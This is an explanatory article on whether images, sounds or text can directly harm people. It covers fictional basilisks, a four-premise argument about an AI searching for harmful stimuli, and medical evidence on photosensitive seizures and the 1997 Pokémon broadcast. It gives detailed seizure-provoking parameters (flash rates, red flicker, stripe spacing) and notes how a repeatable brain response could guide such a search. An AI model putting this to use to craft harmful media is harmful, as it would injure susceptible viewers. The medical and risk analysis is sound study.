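# Can images, sounds or text directly harm people? The documented cases and what AI optimisation could add

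## What a cognitive hazard is and how to judge the evidence

A cognitive hazard is an image, sound or text that harms a person who merely perceives it, even if they don't consent to or believe anything. Such hazards are common in myth and science fiction, and doctors know of a few real ones. The best documented is flashing light, which triggers seizures in a small minority of people. Some writers on AI risk fear that an advanced AI could produce far more harmful media, able to injure or incapacitate people through an ordinary screen or loudspeaker. How seriously to take that fear depends on what media have done to people so far and what happens when computers search for media that strongly affect the brain.

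### Pattern, meaning and energy

Stimulus-driven harm comes from the physical properties of an image or sound, such as its flash rate, whatever the person believes about it. For example, flashing light or certain patterns can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, even if they have never heard of the condition.

Meaning-driven harm depends on what the person understands, fears or expects. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) imagines a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a faraway war. If a letter reporting his death arrives while she is alive, she will spend her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. The same letter in a language she could not read would not distress her. Expectation can also cause physical symptoms, which doctors call the nocebo effect. For example, a patient who has read that a pill causes headaches may get one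 after taking a pill with no active ingredient.

The definition excludes physical injury caused simply by loudness or brightness. A loud enough siren destroys sensory cells in the inner ear whether the listener is awake or asleep, because the damage depends on how much energy reaches the tissue and hardly at all on the pattern of the sound. This distinction matters for AI because whoever composes a file controls its pattern and meaning, but the amplifier or screen backlight limits how much energy it can deliver.

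In real events, harm can come from both pattern and meaning. Bostrom says in a footnote that some of the many viewers made ill by a 1997 Japanese cartoon broadcast may have had "epidemic hysteria" rather than a reaction to the strobing light.

### From Medusa to the "cognitohazard"

In ancient legend, Medusa and a reptile called the basilisk kill with a glance, through magic or sheer terror. Twentieth-century science fiction writers introduced a different cause of harm, information that a mind cannot process safely. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Basilisks* lists dozens of examples. In A. E. van Vogt's stories of the 1940s, aliens plant hypnotic commands in people by showing them simple line patterns. In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), an interstellar broadcast begins as a lesson in symbolic logic and builds to concepts that destroy any mind clever enough to follow them. In a 1978 story by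 Christopher Cherniak, a riddle puts people into comas, and the entry quotes a tentative explanation of the riddle as "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine".

The British writer David Langford wrote the best-known version of the idea, "BLIT", a short story that *Interzone* published in 1988. A terrorist sprays a computer-generated pattern called the Parrot onto walls, wearing goggles that scramble his view of it. Four policemen look at his stencil and die. He dies later in a cell, when his mind reassembles the pattern from the distorted glimpses he remembers. *TechScape*, a Guardian newsletter reposted by Going International, calls "BLIT" perhaps the first clear example of the theme, though the earlier stories by van Vogt and Cherniak seem to be clear examples too.

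Langford's sequel, *comp.basilisk FAQ*, is written as a newsgroup's answers to common questions. The journal *Nature* printed it in 1999, and Langford revised it in 2006. In the story, most websites are allowed to carry only plain text because any picture might kill. The fictional explanation is that the mind is a formal computing system, which can be crashed by thoughts it is "physically or logically incapable of thinking".

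Langford described the origin of his idea of harmful images in an essay, *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*. He had read Douglas Hofstadter's account of Gödel's theorem, which proves that any consistent set of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He had also read about the flaws of pattern-recognition software. He writes that the two came together "in a blaze of implausibility", and he hopes that such images are impossible.

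The part of the idea that comes from Gödel is a weak guide to real brains. An unprovable statement does not halt or damage the system that fails to prove it, and mathematicians go on proving other theorems in the same system. The part that comes from software has held up better. Researchers have since found adversarial perturbations, which are small calculated changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. But the network keeps running after the error and does not crash.

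Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992) moved the hazard onto a computer network. A hacker in a shared virtual world opens an image file that crashes his computer and damages his brain.

The word "cognitohazard" comes from SCP, a collaborative fiction project about a secret organisation that locks away dangerous anomalies. SCP Wiki's *Dr. Mackenzie's Glossary of Terms*, an informal guide for contributors, applies it to objects that are "dangerous to sense or perceive" through any of the senses. The guide uses "infohazard" for things that are dangerous to know about, which can spread when people tell each other about them. Some writers on AI risk use "cognitohazard" more loosely for any information that harms the person who knows it, even a tune that sticks in the head.

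The standard reference in philosophy is Bostrom's typology of information hazards, which he defines as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Much of the typology therefore concerns harm to people other than the reader. For example, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen does not harm the biologist who studies it, but someone might use it to make the pathogen. Because the definition covers only true information, it also leaves out much that matters for cognitive hazards. A flashing light is neither true nor false, and a false rumour of poisoning can make people feel ill.

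Three of Bostrom's categories still come close. An evocation hazard arises when the manner of presentation, rather than the content, triggers unwanted mental states, as when a vivid description has an effect that dry prose would not. A psychological reaction hazard is information that lowers well-being through sadness or disappointment, as in the example of the mother's letter. A neuropsychological hazard is a bad effect on the psyche that comes from the particular way human brains are built, and that a more "idealized" mind would escape. Bostrom includes photosensitive epilepsy here, as a real counterpart to the myth of Medusa. But this category is wider than stimulus-driven harm, since it also includes the slow rewiring of the brain through learning and a finding that too much knowledge can impair some kinds of memory. He classes it with temptation and bias under risks of irrationality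 and error, although seizures fit poorly there.

Bostrom also suggested that future "hyper-stimuli", such as highly immersive virtual reality, might be enormously addictive. That is a milder prospect than Langford's, and Bostrom did not link it to an AI that deliberately searches for such stimuli.

### The argument about AI in four premises

The fear that an AI could produce something like the Parrot needs four premises:

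1. Stimuli exist that are much more harmful than any on record.
2. A search can find them.
3. They work on people whom nobody measured during the search.
4. They reach people who cannot escape them or filter them out.

One argument that stronger stimuli exist is that people have tried very few of the possible inputs. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of humans to a badly designed AI that counts as safe only because it has coped with the small range of inputs on which it was tried. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots can take 2<sup>10,000</sup> forms, roughly a 1 with 3,010 zeros after it, and people have seen almost none of them. But nearly all of those pictures look like the same grey static, so the number of possible pictures is by itself weak evidence of how many different effects they could have.

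Even if a harmful image, sound or text exists, a search may not find it. To tell whether they are getting closer, searchers need each attempt to produce some response they can compare with the last. In Langford's sequel, the inventor and most of the staff at his laboratory are believed to have died in his final experiments. Such deaths would provide little data to guide a search, so a more patient searcher would have to start with mild reactions in volunteers and work upwards. The searcher could instead use a brain-encoding model, a computer model that predicts the brain activity an image, sound or sentence will evoke, but the result would then depend on how well the model's predictions hold for extreme inputs.

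The premise about unmeasured people distinguishes a weapon against the public from a weapon against one person. In a talk titled *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the speaker worries about video, audio and text that a machine generates live for "my particular brain", using his history of online interactions. Such material could affect him powerfully and still have no effect on someone else. Even with this tailoring, the harms he describes are addiction, outrage and buying whatever soda the machine recommends, which fall well short of injury.

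People can escape a hazard by closing their eyes, covering their ears or switching off the device, and software can inspect a file before anyone sees it. A hazard that needs a minute of steady attention is easier to escape than one that needs a tenth of a second.

The full conclusion requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 6% chance. A weaker conclusion can still hold if a premise is false. For example, if harmful stimuli work only on the person whose responses guided the search, that person is still in danger.

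### Four measures

Four measures make it possible to compare cases as different as a cartoon and a rumour: the share of people affected, the severity and duration of the harm, how reliably it can be reproduced, and how easily people can escape it. Langford's fictional Parrot is at the extreme on all four, because it reliably kills nearly anyone who sees it, and a glance is enough, so there is no time to look away.

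Reports often give the number of people affected but not the number exposed, and both are needed to calculate the share affected. A count of hospital visits means little without knowing how many people saw or heard the same thing. It also matters who they were, since a rate among patients at an epilepsy clinic does not carry over to the general public.

Severity ranges from discomfort that ends when the image does, through headache and seizure, to lasting injury and death. Duration needs its own entry because a faint effect may outlast an alarming one, which can pass without leaving any lasting effect. Some serious injuries are also indirect. The same seizure, triggered by the same light, is more likely to cause a serious fall at the top of a staircase than in an armchair.

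Reproducibility covers whether the effect returns when the same person meets the stimulus again, whether it appears in other people, and whether a second laboratory gets the same result. It matters for the premise about search because, if a person's response varies more between showings of the same image than between two different images, a search that changes the image step by step has very little information about which changes strengthen the effect.

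How easily a person can escape depends on how long after first exposure the harm occurs, whether they notice anything in that time, and whether looking away or switching off the source stops the process. Sound is harder to shut out than pictures. A reader can put down a text but may keep thinking about it.

### What different studies can establish

A case report is a doctor's account of one or a few patients. It can show that a harm followed an exposure at least once, and for rare or grave harms it may be the only evidence, because no ethics committee would let researchers cause them deliberately. It doesn't count everyone who was exposed, so it can't show what share of them were harmed. It is usually weak evidence of cause too, because people fall ill in front of screens for many reasons. The evidence is much stronger if the symptoms stop when the stimulus stops and come back when it returns.

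Researchers can estimate what share of exposed people were affected by surveying a large group about who was exposed and what they felt. But the answers are vulnerable to faulty memory and suggestion. People who have heard on the news that a programme made viewers ill will think back for symptoms of their own, and those who felt something are more likely to reply. A survey alone can seldom separate the effects of the stimulus from the effects of the news about it.

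A randomised trial can separate them by assigning people at random to get either the stimulus or a harmless substitute. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce then comes from the stimulus. A second random split, in which half of each group hears a warning beforehand, can show whether pattern or meaning causes the symptoms. Symptoms that follow the stimulus regardless of the warning are stimulus-driven, while those that follow the warning, even in people who got the substitute, are meaning-driven.

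Trials are usually small and limited to mild discomforts in healthy volunteers, so they are poor at ruling out rare harm. Suppose an image causes seizures in one person in 10,000. An experiment on 50 volunteers would have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one such person, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 volunteers. A broadcast to a million viewers would reach about a hundred such people. As a rule of thumb, when none of *n* people is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 6% for 50 people.

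Laboratory recordings, made with electrodes on the scalp or in the brain or with a scanner, are the best evidence of mechanism. They show which part of the brain responds and how fast, and they do not depend on what the person remembers or wants to report. But a change in brain activity is not in itself an injury, since every sight and sound causes one. Even an abnormal response may be harmless at the time. For example, a person exposed to flashing light can have a photoparoxysmal response, an abnormal brain-wave pattern that doctors use to diagnose photosensitivity, without having a seizure or feeling anything.

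## How flashing light and striped patterns cause seizures

A seizure is a burst of abnormal, synchronised activity among brain cells. The person may convulse, jerk briefly or stare blankly for a few seconds. Most seizures have no obvious trigger, but in people with photosensitive epilepsy, flashing light or striped patterns can cause them. Doctors have described cases since the nineteenth century. In *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof-of-principle trials*, Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher (2025) still call the mechanisms "largely unknown", though researchers broadly agree on the main steps.

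### From a flash to a seizure

The visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, so a larger image activates more of it. Each flash makes many neurons in the activated area fire at nearly the same moment, and regular flashing repeats this. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024) state in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* that an image can cause a seizure only if it stimulates enough neurons and their firing is sufficiently rhythmic and synchronised. In most people, inhibitory signals between neurons limit this activity, but in photosensitive people this control seems to be impaired, so the activity grows and spreads.

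Hanif and Musick (2021), in *Reflex Epilepsy*, suggest that photosensitivity results from weak inhibition by GABA, the main chemical that neurons use to quieten one another. Evidence from drug tests fits this explanation: diazepam, which strengthens the effect of GABA, abolished the photoparoxysmal response in all seven tests that Löscher and Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité (2025) list in the second part of their review. But drugs that work in different ways also suppress the response, so the diazepam results don't prove the explanation.

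The activity can travel forward from the visual cortex to areas that control movement, where it causes jerks or a convulsion. Hanif and Musick argue that seizures which seem to begin across the whole brain at once usually begin in one place and spread quickly. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a subspecies of baboon in Senegal that naturally has photosensitive seizures. When researchers removed the cortex at the back of the brain on both sides, the abnormal discharges stopped. In human patients, areas beyond the visual cortex are also unusually excitable, which may help the activity spread.

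The evidence on synchrony is less clear. In 2003 Parra and colleagues measured gamma oscillations in 10 photosensitive patients and 8 other people during flashing light. These oscillations are rhythms of 30 or more cycles a second that arise when groups of neurons fire together. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) reports that the patients' gamma activity was more synchronised than normal just before a photoparoxysmal response.

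Benedetto, Steinwurzel and colleagues (2026), in *Altered cortical synchronization in photosensitive idiopathic generalized epilepsy*, found a different pattern when no abnormal discharge was under way: patients' brain responses to flashes were stronger than healthy people's, but their timing was less consistent. They showed 15 patients and 21 healthy people repeated three-second bursts of flashes and compared the timing of the response from one burst to the next.

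Both findings could be right if a photosensitive person's cortex is excitable and poorly coordinated most of the time, and synchronises only shortly before a discharge. Medication could also explain the newer result, since 12 of the 15 patients were taking anti-seizure drugs. An earlier study found more consistent timing in untreated patients with a related epilepsy than in healthy people.

### Why still stripes can act like flicker

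In 1953 doctors described a boy who had seizures when he looked at striped curtains or his father's striped tie. Stripes don't flash, so the rhythm that triggers the seizures must come from somewhere other than the image.

To explain why still patterns can trigger seizures, Hermes, Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Winawer (2017) turned to brain recordings from people without epilepsy. Regular, high-contrast stripes (gratings) evoke strong gamma oscillations in the visual cortex even when the image is still, but clouds and many other natural scenes do not. The images that evoke strong gamma oscillations are also the ones most likely to trigger seizures. On this account, stripes cause the cortex to generate its own rhythm, without the external rhythm that flicker imposes.

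An image can increase activity in the visual cortex either by producing a gamma rhythm, which occupies a narrow band of frequencies, or by raising the general level of firing without any rhythm. Winawer told Medical Xpress (2017) that photosensitive epilepsy is linked specifically to the rhythm, not to the overall rate at which neurons fire. If so, the image that excites the visual cortex most is not necessarily the most dangerous. The theory also suggests that an image can be made safer by lowering the contrast, changing the width of the bars or crossing the stripes to make a plaid, all of which weaken the gamma rhythm.

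Experiments with colour provide further support. In a separate experiment by Parra and colleagues, switching between red and blue or red and green triggered many more abnormal discharges in photosensitive people than switching between blue and green. *The gamma response to colour hue in humans* reports a similar pattern in the strength of gamma oscillations. The match is imperfect because the colour changes that provoked discharges were much faster than those in the gamma experiment.

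Gamma oscillations are a good guide to which images are risky, but they explain less well why, because all of this evidence is correlational. *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* notes that the oscillations might be an early stage of the abnormal discharge, or a reaction to the same images that helps prevent it. Another possibility is that the risk comes from the brain failing to weaken the oscillations. They normally weaken when a large high-contrast grating moves faster, and *Visual gamma oscillations predict sensory sensitivity in females* suggests that this protects the brain from overstimulation. One patient with epilepsy didn't show this weakening, but one patient is very little evidence.

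### Which stimuli are most provocative

Hanif and Musick consider flash rate the most important factor. Rates from about 3 to 60 flashes a second can trigger seizures, and the risk is highest at roughly 15 to 20. Some patients may respond only to a narrow band of rates, while others respond to nearly every rate that doctors test. Those who respond to a wide range are more vulnerable in daily life.

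Older televisions flickered at the mains frequency, 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in the United States. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* (Hayashi, Miura and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that 49% of photosensitive patients respond to flicker at 50 flashes a second, but only 15% at 60. Doctors used to remark that European patients commonly had their first seizure in front of a television. Modern screens do not flicker in this way, so the remaining danger comes mostly from the content they show.

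The risk also rises with the difference in brightness between each flash's light and dark phases. Deep red light is more likely to trigger seizures than other colours, even when it is fairly dim. The cartoon that made hundreds of Japanese children ill in 1997 alternated red with blue.

The size of the flashing area also affects the risk. According to Fisher and colleagues, flashes become a risk when they fill at least 10% to 25% of the visual field. The flashing lights of police cars rarely trigger seizures, perhaps because they seldom fill that much of the view. Sitting further from a screen helps because the screen then fills less of the view.

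*A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (Hibbard, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the risk of a seizure from stripes increases with their contrast and brightness, and in direct proportion to the area of visual cortex they stimulate. Stripes are most likely to trigger a seizure when they are even in width and spacing, with about three pairs of light and dark bars per degree of vision (a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). Such patterns are rare in nature but common in towns. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* (Strzelecka, Mazurkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) lists clothes, window blinds, escalators and ceiling tiles as common triggers.

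Researchers know less about how these factors combine. Jordan and Vanderheiden note that most experiments varied one factor while keeping the others at highly stimulating levels. Sensitivity also varies between people, so researchers cannot name a level that is safe for everyone. In rare cases people have responded to a single bright flash or to the flash of a phone camera. One person could reportedly have an abnormal response by imagining flashing light.

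Seizures start within seconds, which leaves little time to escape. Closing both eyes is a poor defence because bright light passes through the eyelids, and Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher report that flashes are most likely to provoke a seizure when they begin just as the patient closes the eyes. Covering one eye with a hand works better because it reduces how much stimulation reaches the cortex. About 10% of patients with television-induced seizures feel a compulsive attraction to the screen and move towards it before a convulsion.

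### How many people are susceptible

About 1 in 4,000 people have photosensitive epilepsy, according to English studies from the 1990s that Fisher and colleagues cite. An earlier review, *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (Fisher, Harding and colleagues, 2005), gave that figure only for people aged 5 to 24, and about 1 in 10,000 for the whole population. Both figures may be too low, because doctors do not routinely screen for photosensitivity and some susceptible people have never encountered a strong enough trigger.

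Estimates for the photoparoxysmal response range from 0.3% to 8% of the general population, which is 12 to 320 times the figure for photosensitive epilepsy. The gap exists mainly because an abnormal brain wave is much easier to evoke than a seizure in everyday life. In 1953 Bickford and colleagues described 27 children with epilepsy whose brain waves became abnormal in flashing light. Five had attacks in ordinary light, fifteen had them only under intense laboratory flicker, and seven had no visible attack.

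The estimates also differ because researchers have tested different groups of people. Several air forces record the brain waves of applicants, who are mostly healthy young adults, and have found epileptic-type abnormalities in 0.35% to 2.4% of them. In a study of 743 healthy children aged 1 to 15, 8.3% had a photoparoxysmal response. Researchers have also defined photosensitivity differently. Specialists now regard a mild response as normal if it is confined to the back of the head and stops when the flashes do, but some older research counted similar responses as photosensitivity.

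Even by the highest estimate, about 92% of healthy children have no abnormal response. The test lamps are usually much brighter than an ordinary screen, so this is good evidence that flicker does not trigger seizures in most people. The evidence is weaker for prolonged exposure because the tests are short.

Photosensitivity is most common in late childhood and adolescence. Among children who had brain-wave recordings at a clinic, the response appeared in 1% of those under 5, 3.5% of those aged 5 to 10 and 4.6% of those aged 10 to 15. Girls and women are about twice as likely as boys and men to have photosensitive epilepsy.

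Photosensitivity runs strongly in families. If one identical twin is photosensitive, the other nearly always is too, and siblings of a photosensitive person have about five times the usual risk. About a quarter of the children of photosensitive mothers have the abnormal response to light, and about half of those develop epilepsy. In families with photosensitive epilepsy, however, the response is about as common in siblings without epilepsy as in siblings with it. People therefore seem to inherit the response and the tendency to have seizures at least partly separately. Geneticists have linked several genes to photosensitivity, but no single gene accounts for most cases.

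### How reliably the response returns

Drug companies have used the photoparoxysmal response for about 50 years as an early test of epilepsy medicines. In a typical trial, a patient with a known response attends for three days. Every hour or so, staff show short bursts of flashes at a series of fixed rates, stopping each burst as soon as an abnormal discharge appears. They record the lowest and highest rates that trigger a discharge. The patient takes a placebo on the first day and the new drug on the second, and staff use the third day to see how long any effect lasts. If the range of rates that trigger discharges shrinks substantially or disappears after the patient takes the drug, the drug has probably worked.

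According to Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher, four patients at each dose are commonly enough. Such small groups would be of little use if the response to flashes varied much from hour to hour. Researchers tested the same drug by this method and by counting spontaneous bursts of abnormal activity. Before treatment, the response to flashes was by far the more stable measure. The response can also persist for years. One patient had almost no response during five years on valproate, a common anti-seizure drug. When she stopped taking it at 17, the response and her convulsions came back, and they subsided when she resumed treatment.

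Löscher and Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité compared the doses at which 14 drugs suppress the response with the doses that doctors prescribe for epilepsy. The correlation was strong, at 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two sets of doses rank the drugs in the same order. But for eight of the drugs, the flash tests came after doctors had settled on a treatment dose, which may have influenced the choice of test dose. The other six drugs provide better evidence because their flash tests came first.

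Two sedatives made patients so drowsy that staff had to wake some of them, yet neither drug reduced the response. This suggests that the response does not depend on how alert or anxious a person feels, as we would expect if the stimulus itself causes the harm.

These trials admit only patients with a reproducible response, so they overstate how stable the response is among photosensitive people in general. They also measure brain waves rather than seizures, which staff try to avoid. Still, few harms from images have such a repeatable warning sign. This sign could guide a step-by-step search for more provocative images, but the results would cover only people who were already susceptible and might not show how to affect anyone else.

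### Seizures in people with no diagnosis

A few people discover during an eye test that they are photosensitive. An electroretinogram measures the retina's electrical response to light, and the standard version includes several seconds of rapid flicker. *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* (Heinrich and Agostini, 2020) describes a 14-year-old boy in Freiburg with no personal or family history of epilepsy. The flicker came in three-second bursts, and he had a seizure during the second. It stopped without treatment, a brain scan showed nothing relevant, and he had no more seizures in the next five months.

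The boy's seizure was the only one in many thousands of tests at the Freiburg clinic over at least 40 years. The clinic mostly avoided the flicker test in people with known epilepsy, so the low rate applies mainly to people without a diagnosis. Heinrich and Agostini suspect that other clinics have seen similar cases but not published them.

A second case shows why "no known epilepsy" can be misleading. Hayashi and colleagues report on a 34-year-old man in Japan who had a convulsion and lost consciousness during the same kind of test. An injection of diazepam stopped the convulsion. He mentioned only afterwards that he had blacked out in seizures four years earlier.

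Consumer products can have the same effect. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two unrelated nine-year-old girls in Italy who had seizures while looking at the same type of toy-like pen. The pen flashes red about 15 times a second. In people sensitive to flashing light, that rate is highly likely to trigger seizures, and red is the colour most likely to do so. Both girls stared and stopped responding for several minutes. It was the first seizure for one of them, while the other had already had a similar episode on a fairground ride with flashing reflections.

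The evidence is strongest for the girl with the earlier episode. Doctors showed her the pen again while recording her brain waves, and an abnormal discharge appeared after three seconds. They tested the other girl only with a standard flashing lamp, which also evoked a response. Both girls took valproate and avoided their triggers. The first had no more seizures over the next 12 months, and the second had none in two years.

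Video games have triggered many more first seizures, though such seizures remain rare. For *First seizures associated with playing electronic screen games* (1995), Quirk, Fish and colleagues collected cases from across Great Britain during two three-month periods. They estimated that games triggered a first seizure in 1.5 of every 100,000 people aged 7 to 19 each year. That figure comes from the era of cathode-ray televisions, and games and screens have changed a great deal since. No comparable modern estimate seems to have replaced it, and Strzelecka and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the frequency of seizures from today's games is still not precisely known.

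Flicker doesn't explain every seizure that happens during a video game. In one study of 35 people who had such a seizure, only 52% had a photoparoxysmal response, though other estimates are as high as 70%. Some of the rest may be sensitive to patterns, and tiredness, lack of sleep and excitement can all make a seizure more likely. Others may have had a seizure that would have happened anyway, since children who play for hours every day will sometimes have an unrelated first seizure while playing.

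### Severity and recovery

Fisher and colleagues report that about 80% of seizures from visual triggers are tonic–clonic, the type in which a person loses consciousness, stiffens and convulses. That figure probably overstates how severe these seizures usually are, since people are more likely to see a doctor after a convulsion than after a few jerks. Hanif and Musick list brief muscle jerks as the most common form, ahead of convulsions and blank spells. Patients often miss the milder signs. In a study of 36 people, only about half of those who jerked during flashing light noticed the jerks.

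Some photoparoxysmal responses with no visible signs may also have small effects. When researchers asked children to make a simple movement during such a response, all the children were slower than usual, which could be dangerous on a bicycle.

Most people recover fully from a single seizure. Fisher, Harding and colleagues found no evidence that exposure to flashing light or patterns makes a person more likely to develop epilepsy later. The light seems to reveal a susceptibility that was already there. Among people who have both the photoparoxysmal response and seizures, 42% have seizures only from visual triggers, so avoiding those triggers may be enough to prevent them. Another 40% have both visually triggered and spontaneous seizures, and 18% have only spontaneous ones. Medication helps many of those who need it. In an early trial of valproate, 15 of 17 photosensitive patients had at least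 80% fewer seizures.

Photosensitivity often lasts into adulthood, though estimates of how often vary. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite a long-term study in which 70% of people remained photosensitive. In a smaller group who took no medication, 10 of 18 were no longer photosensitive by their mid-twenties. The outlook for seizures is better. In a study of 35 people with pattern-sensitive epilepsy, 80% were seizure-free after an average of almost 14 years, although better television screens may partly explain this.

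Serious outcomes are rare, but a convulsion can cause a fall or an accident, and one that lasts longer than about five minutes is a medical emergency whatever triggered it. Flashing light can also affect the heart through the brain. During a routine brain-wave test, the heart rate of one patient with known photosensitive seizures fell to 12 beats a minute. A single case in someone already susceptible does not show how often this reaction occurs.

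## The 1997 Pokémon broadcast

On the evening of 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pocket Monsters*, known abroad as *Pokémon*, made hundreds of children across Japan ill within minutes. It is the largest known event of its kind, and it shows how a general audience reacts to an image that strongly provokes symptoms, which tests on patients in a clinic cannot show.

### The flashes

The episode started at 6:30 pm on TV Tokyo and its partner stations. In it, the heroes travel inside a computer, where the character Pikachu blows up missiles with a bolt of electricity. The animators drew the explosion as red and blue light alternating about 12 times a second. The sequence most doctors blame came at about 6:51 and lasted around four seconds, though some accounts say up to eight.

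Animators called this technique "paka-paka", and it was common in Japanese cartoons. A producer said that most earlier episodes contained virtually identical sequences. *The Pokemon Panic of 1997*, a Skeptical Inquirer article by the journalist Benjamin Radford (2001), treats this as a puzzle, since the earlier episodes had caused no known illness.

Hatakeyama and Kubo (2000), in *Pokémon Story*, use TV Tokyo's internal investigation to show how the episode differed from earlier ones. It had 25 passages of a second or more with flashing, strobe effects or very quick cuts, while the previous 37 episodes averaged 7.6. It also made the whole background flicker between red and blue, which none of those 37 had done. Kubo helped produce the cartoon, so he was not a neutral observer, but these figures do not make its producers look good.

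People who were not susceptible noticed nothing odd. One producer had seen the episode many times during voice recording, watched it again at home that evening and carried on as usual. A TV Tokyo employee phoned his children, who watched every week, to ask how the episode had been, and they didn't know why he was asking. The makers had screened the episode before it aired, but a few healthy adults are very unlikely to detect such a rare hazard.

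### The first evening

According to Japan's fire agency, 618 children had gone to hospital by 7:30 pm. The agency's final count was 685 people, 310 male and 375 female, most of secondary-school age. TV Tokyo later knew of about 750, perhaps because some families drove to hospital themselves. Counts of those who stayed overnight range from 135 to 208. Many patients recovered on the way to hospital, but three were unconscious when admitted and two stayed for more than two weeks.

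Some of the 685 people carried by ambulance had headaches, nausea or disturbed vision rather than seizures, although Salon's *Dangerous cartoons* (1999) reported that all of them had epileptic seizures at the same moment. The ambulance count also missed some seizures. In Aichi, the prefecture around Nagoya, ambulances carried 60 people, but doctors there later followed 103 patients who had had seizures.

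The public broadcaster NHK first reported the illnesses at 8 pm, according to Hatakeyama and Kubo, while another reconstruction puts NHK's first television report just before 10 pm. Earlier that evening, a doctor who seems to have noticed the connection in his own patients had phoned TV Tokyo about five children with convulsions. All five had been watching the cartoon, and he asked what kind of programme it was.

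Radford writes that several stations replayed the flashing scene in news coverage and that more children then fell ill, though nobody knows how many. TV Tokyo refused requests for the footage, but stations might have used home recordings. Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence about the cause, because children who watched a replay saw the flashes and heard the alarming news at the same time.

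### What doctors found in the patients

A 1999 survey of the Aichi patients by Takada and colleagues found that 76% had never had a seizure before and that most of the seizures were tonic–clonic, according to a summary by Hayashi and colleagues. In Yamaguchi, a prefecture of about 1.5 million people, a separate team led by Takashi Hayashi found 12 affected children with no history of epilepsy. Ten had tonic–clonic convulsions and two fainted. Brain-wave recordings showed epileptic abnormalities or photosensitivity in 11 of the 12, which suggests that the cartoon revealed a susceptibility they already had.

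Results were less uniform in a larger group. Researchers followed 98 people who had seizures after watching and sorted 76 of them by their brain waves. Thirty-five had abnormal activity in a routine recording, another 18 had only a photoparoxysmal response to test flashes, and the remaining 23 had neither. Some of those 23 may have fainted or panicked instead of having an epileptic seizure. The standard test, which uses a white strobe lamp, may also have missed people who are sensitive mainly to colour.

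Several small studies suggest that colour helped trigger the seizures. Tobimatsu and colleagues examined four boys who had seizures during the episode (*Chromatic Sensitive Epilepsy*, 1999). None had previously had a seizure without a fever. All four were more sensitive to rapid changes of colour than to black-and-white flicker, and the researchers proposed that they had a distinct variant of photosensitive epilepsy. In another group of four patients, two did not respond to the standard flashes.

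Takahashi's work suggests how a fairly dim television picture could affect children who might not react to a bright lamp. Strzelecka and colleagues report that he used deep red flicker and flickering patterns at only 10 to 20 candelas per square metre, several times dimmer than a white page on an ordinary monitor. He concluded that such flicker can reveal hidden photosensitivity in healthy young people. This fits the high share of affected children who had never had a seizure before, since a child can be sensitive to large areas of flickering red but seldom see any.

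The timing also suggests that the red and blue sequence caused the seizures. Discover's *When late night scifi becomes reality* quotes a report on four other patients, who all had seizures at around 6:50 pm, when the red and blue flashes appeared. Coincidence can't explain such a cluster. If one child in 1,000 has a first seizure each year, fewer than one first seizure would be expected by chance among seven million children in 40 minutes.

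Most patients had no further seizures. Over the next three years, 22% of the 103 Aichi patients had another. In a five-year follow-up of 91 of them, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004, Okumura and colleagues reported that 25 had had at least one more seizure. Twelve of those 25 already had a diagnosis of epilepsy, and brain-wave recordings indicated that 10 of the other 13 had it too. The later seizures therefore seem to reflect an underlying condition rather than an injury from the broadcast, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that the first seizure made later ones more likely.

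### Milder symptoms and the mass-illness theory

Many more children felt unwell without having a seizure. Yamashita and colleagues surveyed 80 primary schools with 32,083 pupils, about half of whom had watched the episode. One pupil had had a convulsion, and 1,002 pupils, about 6% of the viewers, reported minor symptoms. In a health ministry survey of 9,209 people aged 6 to 18, 10.4% of the 4,026 who had watched reported some symptom. A survey in Saitama, north of Tokyo, found symptoms in about 5% of children.

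The often-cited figure of 12,000 ill children came from the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* and local education boards, which asked schools about symptoms in the days after the broadcast. Radford and Bartholomew, in *Pokémon Contagion* (2001), accept that a "minuscule fraction" of these children had photosensitive seizures. They attribute the rest to mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group by suggestion. In their view, dramatic news reports about the first patients made other children anxious, which caused their symptoms.

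They argue that photosensitive epilepsy is far too rare to explain symptoms in 6% of viewers, and that the common complaints, such as headache, dizziness and vomiting, are more typical of mass psychogenic illness than of seizures. They also note that the number of reported cases rose from about 700 to about 12,000 only after the news had spread and children had talked about it at school. Radford adds that Japanese pupils were under exam stress and a strong pressure to conform, but this is weak evidence because the same would be true of many other weeks without such an outbreak.

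The timing contradicts the theory for the hospital cases. Radford concedes that most children were watching in separate homes, so any contagion had to spread through the news. But 618 of the 685 hospital cases (90%) occurred before 7:30 pm, at least half an hour before the first news report. A few of these children might have been reacting to a frightened brother or sister in the same room. At 11 pm TV Tokyo was still reporting about 200 cases, so the rising totals in the news that night partly reflect slow counting rather than new illness.

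The later jump to 12,000 is also poor evidence of contagion, because the first figure covers people who went to hospital and the second covers pupils who told a survey that they had felt unwell. Nobody counted mild headaches on the Tuesday night. The 12,000 was not a national total either. If 6% of the 3.45 million viewers aged 4 to 12 had symptoms, there were more than 200,000 mild cases.

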